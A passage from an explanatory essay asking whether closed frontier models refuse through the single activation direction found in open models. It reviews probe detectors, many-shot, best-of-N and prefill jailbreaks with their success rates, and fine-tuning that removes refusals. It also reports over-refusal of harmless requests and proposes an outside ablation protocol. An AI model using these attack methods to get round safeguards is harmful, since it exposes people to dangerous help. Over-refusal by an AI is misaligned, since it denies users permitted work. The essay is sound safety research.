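| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
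| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

On short prompts, the simple linear probe did nearly as well as Gemini reading the text. It missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms on security questions. This is the paper's best evidence that a linear probe can detect harm from a closed model's activations, since these inputs were closest to the training data.

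The near-total failure on long prompts probably comes from averaging. The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens of computer code, with a harmful request placed before, within or after it. In an invented example where 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and 899,900 harmless ones each score −1, the overall average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, but the highest running average is close to 5. The second linear probe had the same weights but missed only 1.7% of long attacks, so the harmful request was still detectable at its own tokens.

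But taking the highest value gives harmless text more chances to cross the threshold. The second probe flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rates are partly due to flagging most conversations on the subject. The non-linear probe balanced misses and false alarms better but still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. They warn that many of the results have large error bars. Sending the 8% of cases where the chosen probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, although the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success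 of attackers who adapt to the defence. They did not test a probe that reads all layers, as Anthropic's does, so the two companies' error rates are not directly comparable.

### What a working probe leaves open

Together the two papers make it likely that harmful content is linearly readable in frontier models, at least for weapons in Claude and cyberattacks in Gemini, though less reliably when the input differs from the training data. They are much weaker evidence about how these models refuse. Neither paper reports removing a probe's direction from the model to see whether refusals stop. Anthropic's probe doesn't correspond to a single direction in the residual stream, because it has separate weights for every layer.

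A linear probe would work on both of the invented models, S and R, because it could read the single harm score in S or add up the three scores in R. But ablating that combined direction does not reliably stop R from refusing. A probe was likely to work on Claude or Gemini whichever design they have, so its success barely changes the odds that one direction controls their refusals.

Probes can also miss parts of the refusal mechanism that are inactive in normal use. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used 861 harmful prompts to look for features whose removal made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer instead of refusing. They found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, but 77 of Llama's and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on the prompts where they mattered. When the researchers ablated only the active features, the number of prompts answered fell from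 roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to dormant features that switch on and restore the refusal once the active ones are removed. Those dormant features would be zero in the ordinary activations used to train a probe, so even a probe that detected harm accurately would miss them.

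## What shared behaviour can and cannot reveal

Traces and probes need the developer's help, but anyone with an account can compare how open and closed models behave. In both, persistent attackers often succeed, the models refuse some harmless requests, light retraining can weaken refusal, and the first few words of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses. These similarities suggest a shared mechanism, but each one supports the single-direction account only if it would be less common in models that refuse some other way, such as the hypothetical model R, which refuses if any of three separate harm scores is too high.

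### Success that grows with examples and attempts

Anthropic's researchers studied prompts that contain many invented conversations in which an assistant helps with harmful requests, followed by a real request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) compares two open models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, with three closed ones, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful reply. The loss fell with the number of examples n according to a power law:

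loss = C · n^(−α)

C is the loss with one example, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added. With invented values of C = 6 and α = 0.5, one example gives a loss of 6, or a 0.25% chance of the harmful reply. With 256 examples, the loss is 0.375 and the chance is 69%.

The power law shared by open and closed models may not reflect a shared way of refusing, because Claude 2.0 learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples in its prompt according to similar power laws. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, suggests that the pattern is a general property of in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt. The attack was also often more effective on larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning. The single-direction account of refusal does not predict either result.

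Safety training did not change the law. According to Rylan Schaeffer, one of the study's co-authors, fine-tuning the models to resist the attack only raised the number of examples the attack needed. In the invented case, doubling C to 12 would raise that number from 256 to 1,024 for the same 69% chance.

A similar pattern appears when an attacker repeats one request many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests to eight open and closed models. They counted a request as a success if any copy got a harmful reply, and checked the flagged replies by hand. The success rate was 94% on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent only once and unaltered, 0.6% succeeded on Claude and none on Gemini.

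Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with another power law, where N is the number of attempts:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

The exponent *b* was similar for many of the models, while *a* varied widely. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where this law comes from. On any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The slower power-law decline appears only in the average over requests of unequal difficulty. In the invented example below, each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half.

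| Attempts | Easier requests | Harder requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

The average climbs slowly because, after the first hundred attempts, only the harder requests are left. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. So b depends on how common very hard requests are, not on what makes them hard.

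The same law appeared when Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems repeatedly. Those models were not refusing anything, so the law can't be a sign of a refusal mechanism. Models S and R would both produce it if their success rates had the right distribution. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and finding it in another closed model would barely help to distinguish S from R.

Llama 3 8B, an open model, was the one clear exception in the data from Hughes's group. Attack success on it rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to a lack of very hard requests, since the attack eventually succeeded on every prompt. A difference between open and closed models in this test is therefore no better evidence about mechanism than a similarity.

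Studies from 2026 extend the comparison to newer models and dispute the exact law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three older closed models, and described a power law that changes to faster, exponential growth when the attack is strong. Biroli argued in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) that the exponent drifts as attempts increase, and that the switch to exponential growth could come from the limited number of requests in the test sets. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100 attempts, so a single smooth distribution of difficulty did not fit.

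Biroli's model describes five open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with one function, using five fitted numbers for each. This fit is weak support for a single direction, even though Biroli's model assumes that one boundary in activation space separates safe text from unsafe text. One of the five is the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has had no safety training. The formula for success over many attempts also uses only the height of the barrier that each request has to overcome, so a language model with several separate barriers could fit equally well if its success rates were the same.

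Some of Biroli's predictions concern temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, so outsiders cannot test those predictions on these models.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The single-direction account predicts this kind of mistake, since if alarming words push the activations along the refusal direction, the model refuses regardless of what the user meant, much as Gemma 7B refused to discuss yoga when Arditi and colleagues added the direction. But almost any imperfect detector of harm would make the same mistakes. Model R, for example, would refuse this question even if two of its three scores were zero, because the third responds to vocabulary.

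The rate of such refusals depends largely on where developers set the threshold, and the rates for open and closed models overlap. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scores models on 166 prompts from 32 categories that frontier models typically refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where refusing raises the score.

| Model | Weights | Score |
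|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5.6 |

These prompts are not all harmless, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the table. Still, the spread among closed models is much larger than any gap between open and closed ones. OpenAI's open model also refused more than its closed GPT-5, although the two have similar training methods.

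Refusals are rare on ordinary requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open models on 100,000 WildChat prompts: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of these refusals may be correct, because the sample probably still contains harmful prompts. The report gives no figures for closed models on this sample, so it can't show whether they do better.

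Standard tests for excessive refusal are also becoming less useful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 public prompts, most of them harmless, and found the older benchmarks "close to saturated". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports fewer excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models and says it wrote harder safeguard tests because the older ones were nearing saturation. A developer could reduce excessive refusals by raising a threshold or adding better training examples, neither of which would require a new refusal mechanism.

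Some refusals from closed models may come from the provider's filter rather than the model. *RefusalBench* (2026), which shares its name with the Hermes test but covers biology research, counts replies blocked by the provider's filter as refusals. Its comparison of 19 models therefore can't distinguish the model's refusals from the filter's blocks.

Knowing which harmless requests a model refuses would be more informative. Suppose that an alarming word and a suspicious-sounding purpose each produce a harm score of 0.7, and that the threshold for refusal is 1 (invented numbers again). Model S adds the scores, so it gives a request with both cues 1.4 and refuses. Model R keeps the scores separate and answers. A closed model that refused requests with both cues, but answered those with either one alone, would look more like S. But a model with one refusal direction could also answer requests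 with both cues, as R does, if it used only the stronger cue.

Small sets of related prompts can reveal more than a benchmark average. In one such set, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmless question about detecting bombs. But Anthropic's researchers chose that set after looking inside the model.

### Refusals that light fine-tuning removes

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its closed models on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an earlier paper led by Xiangyu Qi, describes how this can undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training, though less. Qi's group later used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety training undone by fine-tuning to write harmful answers to a benchmark's 330 requests.

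Open models lose their refusals in much the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before this fine-tuning. The rate rose to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

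If one direction controls refusal, a few small changes to the weights could suppress it. But other mechanisms could fail just as quickly. For example, fine-tuning could raise model R's refusal threshold from 1 to 7. R would then answer a request with scores of (6, 3, 0), even though all three scores still worked. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this in open models, where fine-tuning removed refusals but hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

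Results with harmless training data are harder to explain with the single-direction account. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B on the same three ordinary tasks and measured how often each model then answered harmful requests.

| Training data | Llama-2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
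| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in both models, though they tested an earlier release of Gemma 7B. Knowing that a model has a refusal direction therefore doesn't let us predict how easily ordinary fine-tuning will erode its refusals. Nor can we infer from erosion in a closed model that it has such a direction.

Closed models add a further problem because the developer controls how fine-tuning runs. Qi and colleagues tried a training objective that penalises changes to the model's probabilities much more for the first five tokens of a reply than for later ones. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under standard training, and Gemma 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. They suggest that companies selling fine-tuning could use such an objective. If a newer closed model kept refusing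 after customers fine-tuned it, the cause could be the company's training objective, its checks on the customers' data or the model itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss of refusals after fine-tuning in 2023 is a poor guide to newer closed models, especially as it was also unusually easy to attack in other ways.

### The first words of the answer

The objective works because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. On the 330-request benchmark, Llama-2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then tested the base model, which has had no safety training. When they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had apparently learned in pre-training that a refusal is usually followed by more refusal, so safety training can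 make a model refuse by teaching it little more than the opening.

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallow refusal to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful reply and then refuse. In training that rewards the model's own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at refusing after one.

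To test this, they wrote the first words of a harmful answer for Llama-2 7B Chat and let the model continue. They then retrained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The table shows how often each version went on to give a harmful answer.

| Length of supplied opening | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
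| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This fits the single-direction account well. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at the formatting tokens just before the reply. If the model decides whether to refuse at that point, a supplied opening comes after the decision. But model R would be equally vulnerable if it read its three scores only once, before it began to write. So the test is better evidence of when a model decides to refuse than of how many directions it uses to decide.

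Even so, sensitivity to supplied openings is probably the best of these similarities for judging a closed model's refusal mechanism. Unlike the power laws, it varies between models, even between two versions of Llama-2 with the same architecture. It may also be related to how well ablation works, since ablation worked less well on open models trained on refusals that were longer or began in varied ways. If that pattern holds more widely, one edit is more likely to switch off refusal in a model that relies on a few stock opening words.

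Shared behaviour is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of models in which a few directions control refusal are sensitive to supplied openings, and so are 50% of other models. Finding this sensitivity in a closed model would give a likelihood ratio of 1.6, raising the probability that a few directions control its refusals from, say, 50% to 62%.

Other training methods also affect how far refusal extends into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two kinds of safety training in three models. On its measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful tokens, the average between the 20th and 100th token was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the new one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the answer from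 49.6% to 21.7% on average across five open models. But these attacks still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time against Llama-3 8B after this training, so the same method can protect two models to very different degrees.

Supplied openings may work for a different reason. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer, and most clearly when researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's reply. The model may still recognise harm in the middle of an answer but not act on it because the tokens that usually trigger the decision came earlier. This resembles the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found.

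Outsiders can no longer test some of the newer closed models by supplying the first words of the reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this method to reach 100% success on Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic retired that model in January 2026, though researchers can still request access, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, does not accept supplied openings. Google's native interface for Gemini 3 doesn't either, but *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) reports testing Gemini 3 models through an alternative interface, which follows OpenAI's format and still accepts supplied openings. Blocking them protects a company's product, but where no interface accepts them, customers lose the most informative test they could run.

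Models that reason before answering complicate the test because their reasoning and their final answer each have a beginning. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) describes tests of both in open models, including gpt-oss. A model might refuse because of its reasoning, however its answer begins. In a small experiment by Reblitz-Richardson, inserted reasoning made gpt-oss refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones, which suggests that reasoning can affect refusal in this way. If a closed model's interface doesn't let outsiders write in the reasoning, they can test at most the beginning of the final answer.

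Outsiders can still observe how a closed model's refusals begin, and whether it ever starts to comply and then stops. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals very often began with "I", which suggests the kind of repetitive opening found in open models. But when it began to comply with a disguised request, it wrote one sentence of instructions and then refused, so its refusals do not depend only on its first words.

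## The access and experiments that would settle it

Customers of a closed model can compare its behaviour with that of open models, but they cannot remove a direction from its activations, the test that would distinguish a model like S from a model like R. The table lists the kinds of access between a customer's account and a copy of the weights, from least to most, with the claims about closed models that each one can test.

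| Access | Same behaviour | Readable harmfulness | Control by few directions | Same components | Cheap removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Output probabilities | Yes | Last layer at most | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning interface | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Developer runs an outsider's protocol | Yes | On trust | On trust | On trust | On trust |
| Remote reading and changing of activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
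| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | If terms allow | If terms allow | If terms allow | If terms allow |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"On trust" means that outsiders have to believe the developer's account of what it did and found.

### Outputs and fine-tuning

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least the ability to query the model. Queries show how a system would behave in practice, whatever its design, so they are enough to test whether a closed model refuses the same requests as open ones. But because they don't examine the design, they are of little use for testing claims about mechanism.

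*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several reasons why audits based only on outputs fall short. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much either, because language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly described a question about detecting a bomb as a request to build one.

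A fine-tuning interface lets customers change a closed model's weights without seeing them. Outsiders could use it to estimate how much retraining it takes to remove refusal, by increasing the number of compliant examples until the model stops refusing. But if it takes many examples, the reason might be the company's controls on fine-tuning and not the model.

### What output probabilities reveal

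Some interfaces report the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out how much of a closed model these numbers reveal. In its last step, a model turns its final activation g into one score per token of its vocabulary:

scores = W · g

W is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each number in the activation. The length of the activation, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same few columns. If a model had a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, the scores for any third prompt would usually be a mixture of the scores for the first two.

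Carlini and colleagues measured a model's width by sending it random prompts, collecting the list of token scores for each, and counting how many of the lists were independent. For Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. Commercial interfaces showed only the five most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. By raising four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fixed fifth, the researchers could recover the full list, except for a constant that is the same for every token and does not affect the probabilities.

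With OpenAI's permission, researchers measured the widths of its older ada and babbage models (1,024 and 2,048) for $1 and $2, and recovered the whole matrix W for under $20. Measuring the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those two widths but asked the researchers not to publish them.

They recovered W only in scrambled form, multiplied by an unknown matrix, and proved that nobody can recover it exactly from the outputs. This matters less for a probe. Someone with the scrambled matrix and a prompt's full list of scores could solve for the last activation in equally scrambled coordinates. A linear probe could learn to detect harmfulness from these just as well, though it would have the same weakness as any probe on the last layer.

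Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go deeper than one layer, because the earlier computation is not linear. The attack therefore does not reach the middle layers, where Arditi's group usually looked for the refusal direction. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. A developer could also disguise a model's width by adding random noise to the last step, as Carlini's group did to make GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

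### Experiments that leave the weights in place

A developer could run the ablation experiment itself on an outsider's instructions, without giving anyone outside access to the model. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's report, but some precautions would help. The outsider could publish the protocol in advance and get the developer to agree to release the result whatever it is, so that it couldn't publish only favourable findings. The outsider could also withhold the test prompts until the developer has committed to a refusal direction. Anyone could run the same code on an open model to check that it reproduces a known result.

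Remote access would let outside researchers run the experiment themselves. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that lets an auditor run any process on a model without copying its parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University, already offers something like this for open models. It hosts large models on shared computers and runs experiments that researchers submit, including ones that read and change activations. The same arrangement could work for a closed model if its developer hosted it.

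Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and submit the tests to be run on the real one. They caution that designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure is still an open research problem. For OpenAI's models, gpt-oss could serve as the mock.

Outside researchers could run most of the experiments that the weights would allow if they had remote access to a model's activations. Ablating a direction in the activations is equivalent to editing it out of the weights, so they could measure how easily such an edit removes refusal, and how it affects other abilities, without making the edit. Measuring how much retraining it takes to remove refusal would also require fine-tuning access. The main advantage of having the weights is that other groups could repeat the work without asking permission.

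### A protocol for the ablation test

The experiment below follows the one Arditi and colleagues ran on open models, with changes to address problems found in later work.

1. Turn off all filters and run the language model alone, once with its usual system prompt and once without one.
2. Find a refusal direction by Arditi's method, using harmful requests on many subjects.
3. From a separate pool, take the first 100 harmful requests that the unaltered model refuses and the first 100 harmless ones that it answers.
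4. Ablate the chosen direction while the model responds to the harmful requests, and add it while the model responds to the harmless ones.
5. Repeat step 4 with 19 random directions.
6. If ablating one direction leaves many refusals in place, record the activations again with that direction ablated, compute another, and remove both. Continue up to five, with matching random controls.
7. Score every reply with a judge that the researchers chose before the experiment, and test the altered model's general abilities.

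A wide mix of subjects matters in step 2 because Joad and colleagues' mixed direction reversed far more refusals than any single category's direction. Step 1 includes two system-prompt settings because a system prompt undid most of the edit in Llama-2. Using both settings also partly addresses a more general weakness of AI tests: Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), calls it "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

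Arditi's group cut replies off at 512 tokens. A frontier model that reasons before answering needs a much higher limit. It should also write its own reasoning with the intervention in place, because Yang and colleagues found that leaving old reasoning in the prompt preserved many refusals.

The random directions need some care. In a model with a width of 4,096, the extent of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so ablating that direction changes almost nothing and the real one wins too easily. A fair control would change the activations by as much as the real ablation does. At each layer, researchers could record *a*, the average amount that the ablation subtracts, and then subtract the same amount along a random direction *u*:

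x' = x − a·u

The addition test uses 19 random vectors as controls, each the same length as the refusal direction. If the refusal direction were no different from them, it would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of producing the largest effect.

Step 6 is meant to catch a model like R and any backup routes that switch on only when the main one fails. Prakash and colleagues found such dormant features in open models. Recording activations again after each ablation would give researchers a chance to see these backup routes.

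### What 100 prompts can show

If a share p of n refusals is reversed, the usual 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 refused prompts, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points when the reversal rate is 50%. If ablation reverses 70 of the refusals, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. If it reverses 20, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. If it reverses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%.

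Detecting some effect takes far fewer reversals. Suppose researchers compare the ablated model with one random control, using only the prompts on which their results differ. If the refusal direction had no special effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of six prompts all going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, which passes the usual 5% test. But reversing six refusals in 100 would be a much weaker effect than the usual finding in open models, although Arditi's weakest edit, on Llama-2 70B with its system prompt, succeeded on only seven of 159 requests. Researchers should therefore judge the experiment by the size of the effect.

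Errors by the judge shrink that size. If the judge mislabels a share e of harmful replies and the same share of harmless ones, and the true share of harmful replies is t, it will report

observed share = e + (1 − 2e) · t

With e = 15%, the error rate of Marbut and colleagues' judge, a model that gave harmful help 80% of the time would appear to do so 71% of the time, and a model that never gave it would appear to do so 15% of the time. With the 1.35% error rate of the best judge in the suffix studies, a true rate of 80% would appear as 79%.

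The test of abilities has plenty of data by comparison. On 10,000 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of 0.8 points, so 2 points is a practical limit for the acceptable loss.

One hundred prompts are too few to compare subjects. If they cover ten subjects with ten prompts each, even ten reversals out of ten in one subject would be compatible with a true rate of 74%. This matters because one edit can affect subjects very differently, as it did in Kimi K2. Testing whether one direction controls refusal in each subject requires about 100 prompts per subject.

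### Readings to fix in advance

Researchers who see the results first can usually find an explanation that fits them, so the table gives one set of rules they could publish before the experiment. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. The upper one, 70, is the lowest of the three rates that Joad and colleagues got with their mixed direction.

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Ablating one direction reverses at least 70 of 100 refusals, adding it causes at least 70 of 100 harmless requests to be refused, both effects exceed those of all 19 random directions, and abilities fall by no more than 2 points. All of this holds with and without the system prompt |
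| Different mechanism | Removing up to five directions reverses no more than 20 refusals in either setting, while the same code reverses at least 70 in an open model where a direction is known to work |
| Partly shared | Anything in between, such as a result that needs several directions, works only without the system prompt, or damages other abilities |

Running the same code on an open model helps detect a weak search, which may be why two studies of gpt-oss-20b disagreed. If the code failed on the open model too, we could conclude nothing about the closed one from the experiment.

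With these cut-offs, 100 prompts sort models reasonably well, and only models with true reversal rates close to a cut-off are likely to land on the wrong side of it. A model with a true rate of 80% would reach 70 reversals in about 99% of experiments, while one with a true rate of 60% would do so in about 2.5%. A model with a true rate of 30% would show 20 or fewer reversals in less than 2% of experiments.

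The rules are stricter than Arditi's claim. Based on the published figures, Qwen would probably count as having the same mechanism, while Llama-2 would count as sharing it only partly because of its system prompt.

The experiment tests whether a few directions control refusal and whether removing refusal costs the model few of its other abilities. Researchers could also use the activations from step 2 to train a probe for harmfulness, which they should test on disguised requests. Claims about shared components need different experiments, such as swapping the outputs of single attention heads between paired prompts, as Frank did in open models.

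### Who had this kind of access by late 2026

Developers have already let others test their models without some of the usual filters. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the company's cyber classifiers switched off, The Next Web reported in September 2026. These tests examined the models' behaviour but not their activations.

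In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group.

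In mid-October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

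One of those categories, the architecture of Anthropic's models, matters a lot for an experiment on refusal. Infobae lists it among the things that employees may not share with METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists it among the things that Anthropic may remove from publications. If employees may not share it, METR could probably still run an ablation with Anthropic's own tools, but it could not compare the models' components with those of open models.

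OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. That access would be ample for the protocol above. Computing time would be a small obstacle, since Hadetskyi and colleagues' experiments on open models averaged 25 GPU-hours per model.

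But the agreed subjects are different. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire comes closest, because its researchers will analyse model internals. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, though it plans to publish findings along the way. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

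Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions.

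Still, the limits on conversations matter less for this experiment than for an investigation of the company's conduct. The evaluator only needs to be able to run code on a checkpoint, read and change its activations, and publish a table of refusal rates. The evaluator should also have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of the work, as Apollo's team of six does under its agreement, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers would then at least learn if the company had ruled out a test.

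### Objections to running the experiment

Developers worry that outside access will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues accept that some internal data are risky to share, because products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct parameters. The ablation test doesn't have to release any such data. Its main results, including all the random controls and both system-prompt settings, are about 24,400 yes-or-no scores, which take up roughly 3 kilobytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model.

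If the work needs richer data, outsiders can do it on site. Casper and colleagues cite as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites, and the confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors. They add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so the company seems to consider the risk manageable.

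Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection. A full report of the experiment would name the layer where the direction works best and perhaps the model's width, and competitors might learn something from both. But readers don't need either number to interpret the result. The developer could publish how many refusals the ablation reversed and give the layer's depth as a rough fraction of the model's, or withhold it.

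The experiment also produces a frontier model that may comply with harmful requests, if only for a few hours. This is the most serious objection, especially after incidents in 2026 in which models broke into outside systems during security tests. Researchers could keep the model without tools or network access, have the judge score replies automatically, and delete the text afterwards. They could also leave out the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, but then they would not know whether refusal works the same way there. As a compromise, they could stop each reply after a few words and record only whether it opens with a refusal, but this could mislead, since Haiku reversed course after one sentence of instructions.

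Publishing the refusal direction would do little harm. It is a list of a few thousand numbers that has an effect only when someone adds it to or subtracts it from the model's activations, which a customer typing text into a closed model cannot do. It probably wouldn't work on other models either, since Gupta and colleagues found that such vectors rarely transfer. Someone who stole the weights could use it, but could also compute a new one with little computation.
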